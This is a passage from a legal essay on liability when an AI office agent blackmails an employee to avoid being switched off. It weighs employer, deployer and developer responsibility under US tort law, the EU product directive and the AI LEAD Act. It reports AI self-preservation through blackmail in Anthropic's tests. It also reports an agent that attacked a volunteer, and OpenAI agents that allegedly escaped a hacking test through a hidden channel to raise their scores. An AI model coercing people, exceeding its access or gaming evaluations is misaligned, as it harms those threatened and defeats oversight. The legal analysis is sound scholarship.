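An affected person who finds out in time will usually look first at whoever was using the agent, which in the invented example is the small firm. The firm set the goal of keeping orders moving, opened its staff's mailboxes to the agent, and would have kept the savings if all had gone well. It was also the only one of the three companies whose people knew of the plan to switch the agent off on Friday. The deployer is one step further back, but it sold the agent as able to read and answer mail and let it send messages without anyone's approval.

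Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent is the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, so it should also be liable when a program writes them. Otherwise a business could cut both its costs and its liability by replacing its staff with AI, which would be a "massive handout to companies".

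The comparison with staff is useful because the law already has detailed rules on when employers are liable for what their employees do. Suppose the small firm had given the work to a clerk, who learned that the clerk's position would be cut and blackmailed the colleague behind the plan. A court would ask whether the blackmail fell within the scope of the clerk's employment.

### When an employer pays for a deliberate wrong

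American courts have long made employers pay for employees' deliberate and even criminal acts that the employers never authorised. An employer can therefore be liable for an employee's blackmail even though it was not part of the job. Courts disagree about how closely the act must be connected with the work.

The traditional test is the employee's motive. Under the second Restatement of Agency, an act falls within the scope of employment only if the employee was "actuated, at least in part by a purpose to serve the master". Courts interpreted this broadly. Judge Learned Hand, for example, thought that a drunken boatswain who knocked a sailor out of his bunk and told him to get to work might have believed he was helping the ship.

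The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, gave up the motive test in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968), a case in which nobody could suggest how the employee might have thought his conduct helped his employer. A Coast Guard seaman named Lane returned drunk from shore leave to his ship, which was being repaired in a floating drydock. On the way to his berth, he turned three large wheels on the drydock wall about twenty times each. This opened valves that flooded the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks, and part of the drydock sank.

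Judge Friendly made the government pay anyway. He reasoned that a business cannot fairly disown accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and that damage by sailors coming and going is characteristic of running a ship. It did not matter that nobody could have predicted what Lane would actually do. But Friendly said the government would not have had to pay if Lane had burned down the bar where he had been drinking, or if he had recognised the drydock's guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that quarrel would have come from his private life.

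Friendly used "foreseeable" here in a different sense from the one in negligence, where it covers risks that a careful person would take precautions against. For vicarious liability, it covers whatever harm an employer should expect from its activity over the long run, even after taking every reasonable precaution. A small firm might therefore persuade a jury that no reasonable business would have guarded against blackmail by office software, and still lose on vicarious liability.

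The Supreme Court of California's *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995) shows the limit of the wider test. California had dropped the motive test decades earlier, in a case where an employer had to pay after its construction worker threw a hammer at another contractor's employee who had interfered with his work. In *Lisa M.*, a hospital technician sexually assaulted a patient while pretending to continue an ultrasound examination. The hospital did not have to pay, because the assault was not "engendered by" the technician's job. His work had given him the opportunity, but nothing that happened in the examination had provoked him.

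The court added that motive is still relevant as evidence, because a misguided act meant to help the employer is more likely to have grown out of the work than one that served only the employee. Chamallas and Finley (2020), in *Commentary on Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital*, regard the case as typical of many courts' reluctance to make employers pay for sexual abuse, which these courts treat differently from other wrongs. Courts might therefore be more willing to hold an employer liable for a workplace threat than for sexual abuse.

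If a court treated the office assistant as a clerk, its threat would look more like the thrown hammer than the assault. The quarrel was about whether the agent should keep handling orders, and its only contact with the employee was through work. The threat might meet even the old motive test, since its purpose was to let the agent keep doing the work the firm had given it.

The firm could reply that the agent was only protecting itself. Anthropic's blackmail tests give this some support. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement had the same priorities and was better at the job, so the fictional company had nothing to gain from the threat. This argument could protect the firm from liability in a state that still uses the motive test. It probably would not under the New York or California approach, because the planned switch-off was an event at work and software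 has no private life that could have supplied the motive. The California court also asks whether the conduct was so "unusual or startling" that it would be unfair to hold the business responsible. The court says this depends on how the wrong relates to the work, not on how often it happens. An agent that reads private mail and writes to people all day is well placed to threaten them with their secrets, though a judge could still find the threat startling.

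Friendly compared his test to the one for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. In most American states, workers' compensation replaces the right to sue one's own employer over an accidental injury at work, so the small firm in the example would probably argue that its employee must claim workers' compensation instead of suing. That insurance covers treatment and part of the lost wages but generally not distress, and states differ on whether it covers illness caused by shock alone. A person outside the firm, such as a supplier whom the agent threatened over a late delivery, would not face this restriction on suing.

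### Software as an employee

All of this assumes that the assistant counts as an employee, and under current law it doesn't. The Restatement (Third) of Agency requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and software cannot agree. A comment to its section 1.04 says that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents or principals. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law classes AI as an object wherever it has ruled on the question. When an object does harm, the law either traces the harm to a person, through product liability or the rules for animals, or treats it as an "act of god" for which nobody pays.

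Calling the agent a tool may not help the affected person as much. Lawyers have long said that whoever uses a computer is responsible for what it produces. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the Canadian chatbot case, collects the older authorities, including a US decision that bound an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. But the judges in those cases relied on the idea that a computer has no will of its own and does only what its programmers direct, which poorly describes an agent that searched a mailbox for a secret. The insurance case was also about a contract. In tort, a person whose tool injures a stranger normally pays only if they were careless with it, so a driver whose brakes fail without warning would normally not be liable.

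Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes applying the employer's rule by analogy. An analogy only requires deciding which existing relationship the new one most resembles, so the software need not give consent or have legal rights. Lior considers analogies to products, animals, "electronic persons" and slaves, and concludes that agency fits best. Lior argues that this familiar rule would let the industry keep developing while its victims get paid.

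Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar result in *The Phantom Agent*. They point out that courts routinely infer intent, or attribute one person's intent to another, when a legal rule requires it. Courts could therefore attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without deciding whether software has a mind. Ayres and Balkin explain in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the issue must be addressed because the use of AI might otherwise entirely escape liability that depends on intention.

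Lior's analogy is attractive because it brings in the scope-of-employment test, which judges developed for deliberate wrongs and have applied to attacks with hammers and fists and to the flooding of drydocks. But it remains a proposal, and it leaves out deterrence. A human clerk who blackmails a colleague can lose the job, pay damages and go to prison. None of that deters software, so deterrence depends on how much the operator has to lose.

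### Careless choice and careless supervision

Some claims avoid the problem because they are based on the operator's own carelessness. Gabison and Xian think two of these would also apply to AI agents. Negligent selection means failing to take reasonable care in choosing who does the work. Negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control them afterwards, and how much monitoring is legally required depends on the context. If an agent passes parts of its task to other agents, the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision, since no human chose those agents.

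Both employer cases mentioned this kind of claim but did not decide it. Friendly noted that he was not discussing employers who knew or should have known that the people they hired had bad tendencies. The patient in California also argued that the hospital should have had a third person in the examination room, but the Supreme Court had taken up only the vicarious liability question. In the running example, the approval screen would have served the same purpose as that third person.

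The small firm probably chose with reasonable care. It bought a widely sold product from an established company, and whether it should also have read published test results is a question about foreseeability. Its supervision is easier to criticise. The earlier estimate put the risk of an episode like this at $15 per customer per year. Suppose the agent sends 20 messages a day and a manager paid $30 an hour needs half a minute to read each one. That is $5 a day, or about $1,250 over a working year, so the Hand formula does not require the firm to read everything. Restricting the agent to the orders mailbox might take the same manager ten minutes, once. If the agent could still do its job, the firm was careless not to do that. (The firm might say that customers write to individual members of staff, and then the sum changes.)

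A related claim is negligent entrustment, which makes a person liable for handing something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk friend. It does not fit the example well. If the firm "entrusted" the mailbox to the agent, a court must again treat software as a person, and the claim adds little to one for poor supervision. If the deployer entrusted the agent to the firm, the claim requires the firm to be unfit to use it, and this firm only wanted its orders to move. Entrustment would suit a deployer that sold an unrestricted agent to somebody it knew to be a stalker, but in spontaneous coercion the danger comes from the agent rather than the customer.

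### The rule for dangerous animals

Animals are an obvious comparison for AI agents because they act on their own and are not legal persons. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and that tendency caused the harm.

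Under this rule, the small firm would owe nothing for the agent's first threat, unless the firm already had reason to expect one. It would have to pay for a second threat even if it had been careful in the meantime. The operator who kept an agent running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh would have been strictly liable for any further attack in that time.

The deployer's 10,000 customers all use copies of one product, so after a single complaint the deployer has reason to know about every copy. By contrast, an owner whose dog bites someone learns little about the neighbour's dog. However, the rule covers owners and possessors, and it's not obvious that a company possesses an agent it has set up for somebody else.

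The words "abnormal for its kind" are harder to apply. Most of the models in the 2025 tests used blackmail, so a defendant can argue that the tendency was normal for an AI agent of the time. The affected person would then have to argue that agents are more like wild animals than domestic ones, and accepting that argument would make every user of an email assistant strictly liable from the first day of use. The sections also cover only physical harm, and most of the employee's loss is not physical.

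### The airline's chatbot and Google's summaries

Two recent decisions have held a business responsible for what its AI system told people. The better known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, posted elsewhere on its website, did not allow this. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

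The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase now often attributed to the airline, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and not as an employee.

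Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation by showing that the airline owed him a duty of care as a customer, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading through carelessness, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Most of these elements are missing in a case of blackmail. The employee bought nothing from the deployer, the secret was true, and the harm came from fear rather than trust. The finding of carelessness also rested on little evidence, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. McCarthy Tétrault expects later defendants to bring evidence of how they trained and tested theirs. A business that cites *Moffatt* as a warning is right not to blame its software, but the decision doesn't make it liable for everything the software does.

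The German case went further in principle. When people searched for the name of a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam, Google's AI summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. It had mixed up the publisher and a related company with unconnected firms. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

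The court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information, for which a search engine is liable only after it learns of an obvious violation. It reasoned that the summary organised the material under its own headings and made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the statements were Google's own. The court also refused to excuse Google because readers could check the links. It saw less need to protect the summaries than ordinary search, since people can use the internet without them.

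The main limit of this ruling for the employee is the remedy. German law lets a person demand, without proving fault, that someone stop interfering with their rights. The publishers asked only for this, and damages under the German Civil Code normally require intent or negligence. The ruling would do little for an employee who has already received a private threat to reveal something true. It would help someone in Shambaugh's position more, since he wanted false statements about himself removed.

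The principle is not settled. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal the Munich judgment. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging, with related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026), that court thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and it did not attribute them to the search engine. The Munich court could also have ruled on narrower grounds, because the publishers had complained to Google in February and the judges accepted that a duty to check might arise only after such a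 complaint.

Neither case required a choice between several companies, because Google trained the model, built the product and ran it. If anything, the Munich court's reasoning supports holding the deployer or the developer liable rather than the small firm, which has no influence over any algorithm.

### The deployer's share

The deployer would say that it employed nobody, because it only sold an assistant and the small firm that bought it gave the orders. The firm could reply that it bought a service, as it might hire a cleaning company, and that the cleaning company is the cleaners' employer. Gabison and Xian note that courts look at the contract and the degree of control to tell an employee from an independent contractor, for whom the client is not vicariously liable. By that test, the deployer has a good deal of an employer's control if the assistant runs on its servers and it can update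 the assistant or shut it off. It has much less if the firm downloaded the software and runs it alone.

Negligence is the simpler claim against the deployer. A claim for careless selection is stronger against the deployer than against its customers, because choosing a model is a large part of its business and it can read the system cards, run its own tests and compare suppliers. The deployer also decides whether there is an approval screen. In the drydock case, Friendly similarly doubted that holding the shipowner liable would prevent many accidents, because the drydock's owner was the one who could put locks on the valves, and most modern drydocks already had them. He still held the shipowner liable because he thought it fair. The small firm's position is somewhat like the shipowner's, except that here the deployer controls the safeguards and a third person suffers the harm.

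### What an operator can be expected to know and control

Many operators are individuals. A hobbyist who installs free software on a home computer has no way to find out how a model behaves when somebody threatens to switch it off. Gabison and Xian observe that users may be badly placed to spot defects in an agent and unable to fix those they find, which is a reason many scholars prefer to hold the companies that supply it liable. Negligence law can take account of this, because a hobbyist who could not have assessed the model was not careless in choosing it. But somebody who doesn't know how an agent will behave has more reason to limit what it can read and whom it can write to, and that takes no expertise.

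Vicarious liability is harder to justify against a hobbyist. Friendly wrote about business enterprises, and the California court wrote about losses that a business should bear as a cost of its operations. A person who runs an agent for fun has no customers to spread the cost over and often no profit to cover it. A court that accepted Lior's analogy could sensibly limit it to businesses, but then a volunteer such as Shambaugh would have to prove that the hobbyist was careless.

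Operators will also say that they gave the agent harmless instructions. This is no defence to vicarious liability, since the Coast Guard was liable for Lane's flooding of the drydock even though it had not told him to do it. It helps only partly against a negligence claim. As Gabison and Xian point out, it is impractical to write down every situation an agent may meet, so even a harmless instruction leaves the agent with much to decide. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had not been told to harm anyone, but its operator had told it to answer people without asking first.

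The hard case is an operator whose agent sends someone a threat even though the operator set a harmless goal, gave the agent narrow access and made reasonable checks. This operator owes nothing under negligence but could owe the full $150,000 under Lior's analogy. A firm that expects Lior's rule to apply can buy insurance or ask its deployer for a contract that covers the loss, but a hobbyist using free software has no deployer to ask for such a contract.

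## The view that the developer should pay for carelessness or a defective product

Some people would make the developer pay because the operator has limited control over what the agent does. An operator who sets a harmless goal and gives the agent narrow access has done most of what it can. Whether the agent then threatens somebody depends largely on how the developer trained the model, which the operator can neither see nor change. Under this view, the developer would not pay for every threat, because the person threatened would still have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective.

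### Why the developer

A developer decides how to train its model for situations in which someone plans to switch the model off. Before release, the developer can test the model in staged emergencies like Anthropic's, which a small firm could not build. When the developer finds a fault, it can correct the fault for every customer at once.

Anthropic's experiments give an idea of the difference. The three added lines of instructions, which any operator could write, prevented more than half of Claude Opus 4's blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical reasoning prevented about six-sevenths of its misbehaviour, and training of that kind also protects customers who would never think of adding the three lines. (The two experiments used different models and different tests, so the comparison is rough.)

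The number of customers matters too. Suppose the developer supplies 200 businesses like the deployer, with two million customers among them. At one episode a year for every 10,000 customers, there would be about 200 episodes a year, with an expected loss of $30 million. If better training would prevent six episodes in seven, it would save about $26 million a year, so under the Hand formula the developer is careless if it leaves out training that costs $5 million. A single deployer's share of the saving is about $130,000, so it would not make sense for the deployer to spend $5 million even if it could retrain the model.

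Lior, who proposed the analogy with employers, thinks the companies that train the most advanced models are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Lior would also hold companies that host and deploy the models partly responsible if their choices contributed to the harm. In the example, the developer knew nothing of the employee's secret or the plan for Friday, and it could not have kept the agent out of the mailbox. There is a good argument for holding the developer responsible for the model's tendency to blackmail, but a weaker one for holding it responsible for what the small firm let the agent read.

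### Careless training, testing or release

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable. The employee would then have to show that the developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of reasonable practice are still forming.

A developer can be liable for carelessness even if its competitors were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. The employee could likewise argue that a precaution was reasonable even if few developers had adopted it.

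A claim about training would identify a gap that the developer should have filled, such as the one Kutasov and colleagues found in Anthropic's safety training. They published their remedy in May 2026. A developer that has since trained a model for office work without anything comparable will find the omission hard to defend, especially since the remedy required only a fairly small set of conversations.

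If the developer failed to run a blackmail test that a reasonable developer would have run, the employee must also show that the test would have revealed the tendency and led the developer to act. The developer could reply that a reasonable test would have found no blackmail, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently scored zero partly because it recognised the test.

A developer that finds a tendency to blackmail in its model and cannot remove it before release can still withhold tools for sending email, start with a few customers, or screen outgoing messages for threats if the model runs on the developer's servers. The employee's claim is strongest where the developer saw blackmail in its own tests and released the model without any of these precautions.

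Since better training would not have prevented every threat, the developer can argue that this one would have happened anyway. If the model makes threats at a rate r₀ without the precaution and r₁ with it, the chance that the precaution would have prevented a particular threat is roughly

(r₀ − r₁) / r₀

The employee needs this to be more than one half. In Anthropic's experiments, training on ethical reasoning reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 3%, which gives 86%. Training on examples of an AI merely declining to misbehave reduced it from 22% to 15%, which gives only 32%, so a developer whose sole fault was to leave out those examples would probably win on causation. Some American courts reason in much the same way about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. (The 22% also covered research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A court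 would want figures for blackmail alone.)

A developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing in negligence, even if the model it sells occasionally threatens someone. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The risk that remains despite reasonable care is also a common argument for liability without fault.

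### Whether a model is a product

In a product claim, the jury considers what the developer sold more than how the developer behaved. The employee must first persuade the court that a model is a product. The 1998 Restatement volume on product liability defines products mainly as tangible goods, and includes other things when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts have been reluctant to extend the definition to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

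The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other things. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed.

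Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims based on the ideas and expressions within it. On negligence, she accepted that the defendants could owe a duty because, on Garcia's account, they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. The judge allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

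A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Garcia had not yet proved any defect. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. No jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it but do not have to.

The distinction between an app and the expression within it is a problem for the employee's claim, because the harm came entirely from a message. The employee would argue that the defect was the agent's tendency to harm people who get in the way of a goal, and that the message was one result of that tendency. That seems right, since the agent also searched the mailbox and chose whom to threaten. The speech defence would probably be weaker than in *Garcia*, because the First Amendment does not generally protect blackmail by humans.

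### What a safer model would be

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, though in 2015 Florida's highest court refused to require this.

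Buyers of an AI office assistant don't expect it to blackmail the staff, so the employee would have little trouble meeting the consumer-expectation test against the deployer. But the developer sold a general-purpose model to a business with its own engineers, and it will argue that such a customer knows models sometimes misbehave. California also limits the test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. A judge there could decide either way whether the test applies, because blackmail is within everyday experience, though model training is far outside it.

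The risk-utility test compares the design with feasible alternatives. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from the office's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh "any benefits of having an available AI chatbot". The employee does not need to make such a broad claim. In California, once the employee shows that the design caused the harm, the developer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule helps the employee considerably because the developer holds all the training records.

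The employee could propose several alternatives, with different evidence for each.

| Alternative design | Evidence for it | Developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ethical reasoning | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 3% | The evidence covers only one company's models |
| Training on scenes like the blackmail test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero | It still misbehaved in situations unlike its training |
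| The training methods of a model that rarely blackmailed | Llama 4 Maverick scored 0% and GPT-4o 15% in 2025 | Those models may do office work less well |
| A separate filter for threatening messages | A filter can stop an explicit threat before it goes out | It would miss veiled threats and block some legitimate messages |

Ethical training is probably the best choice, because it reduced several kinds of misbehaviour and addresses the cause the researchers identified. The filter's advantage is that a jury can easily understand it. Either alternative must have been feasible when the developer sold the model. A plaintiff suing over a model released in May 2025 would have to show that a reasonable developer could already have found the ethical training, while one suing over a model released now could point to published results.

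Florida's complaint is much less specific. The state proposes a ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features" and says OpenAI should have listened to its safety scientists and kept its safety teams. These proposals do not describe a design, though they may be sensible criticisms of the company. An employee who pleaded a case this way could lose in a state that requires an alternative design.

### Failure to warn

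The employee would never see a warning from the developer, so an employee who sues for failure to warn has to argue that the deployer or the small firm would have acted on one. The developer might usefully have explained that the model has threatened people in tests when they planned to replace it, and that customers should not let it read private mail or send messages without approval. The small firm could then have restricted the agent to the orders mailbox in ten minutes. If the firm admits that it clicks through every warning, the claim fails on causation.

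The developer normally deals with the deployer, not the small firm. In California and some other states, a supplier can meet its duty by warning a knowledgeable business customer, if it can reasonably rely on that customer to pass the warning on. A developer would cite its system card as that warning, though a long technical document may not give a software company much reason to warn its customers about blackmail. The defence would be harder to use if the developer sold access directly to hobbyists.

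A warning also does not excuse a dangerous design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. If $5 million of training would have prevented most of the threats, telling two million customers to be careful would not excuse the developer for skipping it.

### General-purpose models and later changes

The developer's best defence may be that it supplied only a component. Under the 1998 Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Otherwise it can leave safety to the company that assembles the product.

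The chemical company DuPont relied on this rule when patients sued it over jaw implants that contained its Teflon and broke down in the body. Federal appeals courts ruled for DuPont because another company had designed the implants, Teflon was a safe material with many uses, and it would have been impractical for DuPont to investigate everything its customers might make.

A developer can argue that a model is like Teflon because it has many uses and cannot threaten an employee until somebody connects it to a mailbox. The employee would reply that the model already had a tendency to blackmail when the developer sold it and would carry that tendency into any product that reads and sends mail. This reply is good if the developer advertises the model for running agents, but weaker if the developer sold it for translating documents and the deployer turned it into an agent.

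In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A developer whose engineers helped the deployer build the office assistant would be open to the same kind of claim, while one that only sold access through a standard interface would have a stronger defense.

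Developers can also blame later changes to the model. Product law generally protects a seller from liability for changes it could not reasonably have expected, such as a customer deliberately removing the safety training. It gives less protection when the change is ordinary customisation. Developers expect deployers to write instructions and rename the assistant, and a new name alone made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave considerably more. A personality file like the one Scott Shambaugh's attacker used is also a normal part of running such an agent.

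This defence is strongest for a company that publishes its model for anyone to download, because the company cannot see or undo what customers do to their copies. Such a company is also least able to correct the model for everyone, and that ability is one of the main reasons for making developers pay.

### The cases and inquiries against OpenAI

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It concerns an intrusion that July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

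LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack to get data that would improve their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST also alleges that OpenAI had switched off the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The legal claims are unlike the employee's. LASST relies on California's computer crime law and its Unfair Competition Law, and asks for an order against further unauthorised access, without damages. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it may sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. (The Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument about diverted staff time in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.)

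The case could still test AB 316, the California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI acted autonomously. LASST cites it to attribute the intrusion to OpenAI. But the computer crime law requires knowing access, and AB 316 removes a defence without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew. LASST therefore also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. An employee suing a developer over blackmail would face the same problem with any claim that requires knowledge.

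LASST also describes OpenAI as both developer and deployer of the agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A win for LASST would therefore reveal little about the liability of a developer whose model someone else was running. As of the latest reports, from early October, the case was at the complaint stage.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the intrusion. The state's ten counts include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The allegations mostly concern self-harm, violence, children's data and false claims about safety. The allegation closest to spontaneous coercion is that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence". Such suggestions would be unprompted but would not be threats.

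In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, without deciding whether OpenAI is liable (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This time the state also cited agents that had hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The request was pending at the end of September.

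Regulators are further from a decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. It is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), but has not described the conduct it is examining. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Washenko (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. These inquiries could lead to penalties, which would not necessarily compensate anyone, but the documents could help a later plaintiff.

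Neither *Garcia* nor any of the published claims in these cases and inquiries concerns an agent that threatened or pressured a person, so an employee who sued over blackmail would be asking a court to decide the question for the first time.

### The European Union's new rules

European law will soon settle some questions that American courts have left open. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products, but if an update substantially modifies an older model, the new rules can apply from the date of the update.

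The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet, and counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption might cover a volunteer project like OpenClaw, but it would not cover a company that built the same code into a commercial product.

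A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, its interaction with connected products and any relevant safety rules. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This makes it hard to deny that the blackmail was a defect by arguing that nobody designed the agent to do it. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

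The employee could sue the deployer as the manufacturer of the assistant and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions, such as leaving out an approval screen, though this defence is weaker if the model already had a tendency to blackmail. A manufacturer normally also has a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. This exception is important for models that run on the developer's own servers. The small firm is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the assistant.

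The directive also helps with evidence. If the employee presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
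- An obvious malfunction causes the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use.

An office assistant that sends a blackmail message looks like an obvious malfunction. Lior suggested to Axios that American courts could draw a similar inference, giving the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where nobody needs to examine the software to infer fault. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the employee shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and most countries will also let it argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

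The employee's claim could still fail because the directive limits which harms are recoverable. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a diagnosed illness would qualify even without physical impact. The employee could then recover treatment costs and pay lost through the illness, plus compensation for distress if national law allows it. Without a diagnosis, the employee has no claim, because purely financial loss and invasion of privacy are not recoverable by themselves.

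### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate would cover more kinds of harm. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue developers. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". The last phrase fits coercion well and could even cover someone who gave in to a threat but suffered no other loss.

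The difference for the employee is large, assuming that the rest of the claim against the developer succeeds.

| Law | With a diagnosed illness | With only distress and lost pay |
|---|---|---|
| Current US tort law | Treatment and distress in many states, lost pay disputed | Little or nothing in most states |
| EU directive | Treatment, pay lost through illness, and distress if national law allows | Nothing |
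| AI LEAD Act | Up to the full $150,000 | Up to $135,000 |

The bill would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care over design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A developer that sold an unreasonably dangerous product would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. For a defective design, the claimant would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The definition of design covers training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that blackmail was outside the design because no engineer had intended it. For a failure to warn, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

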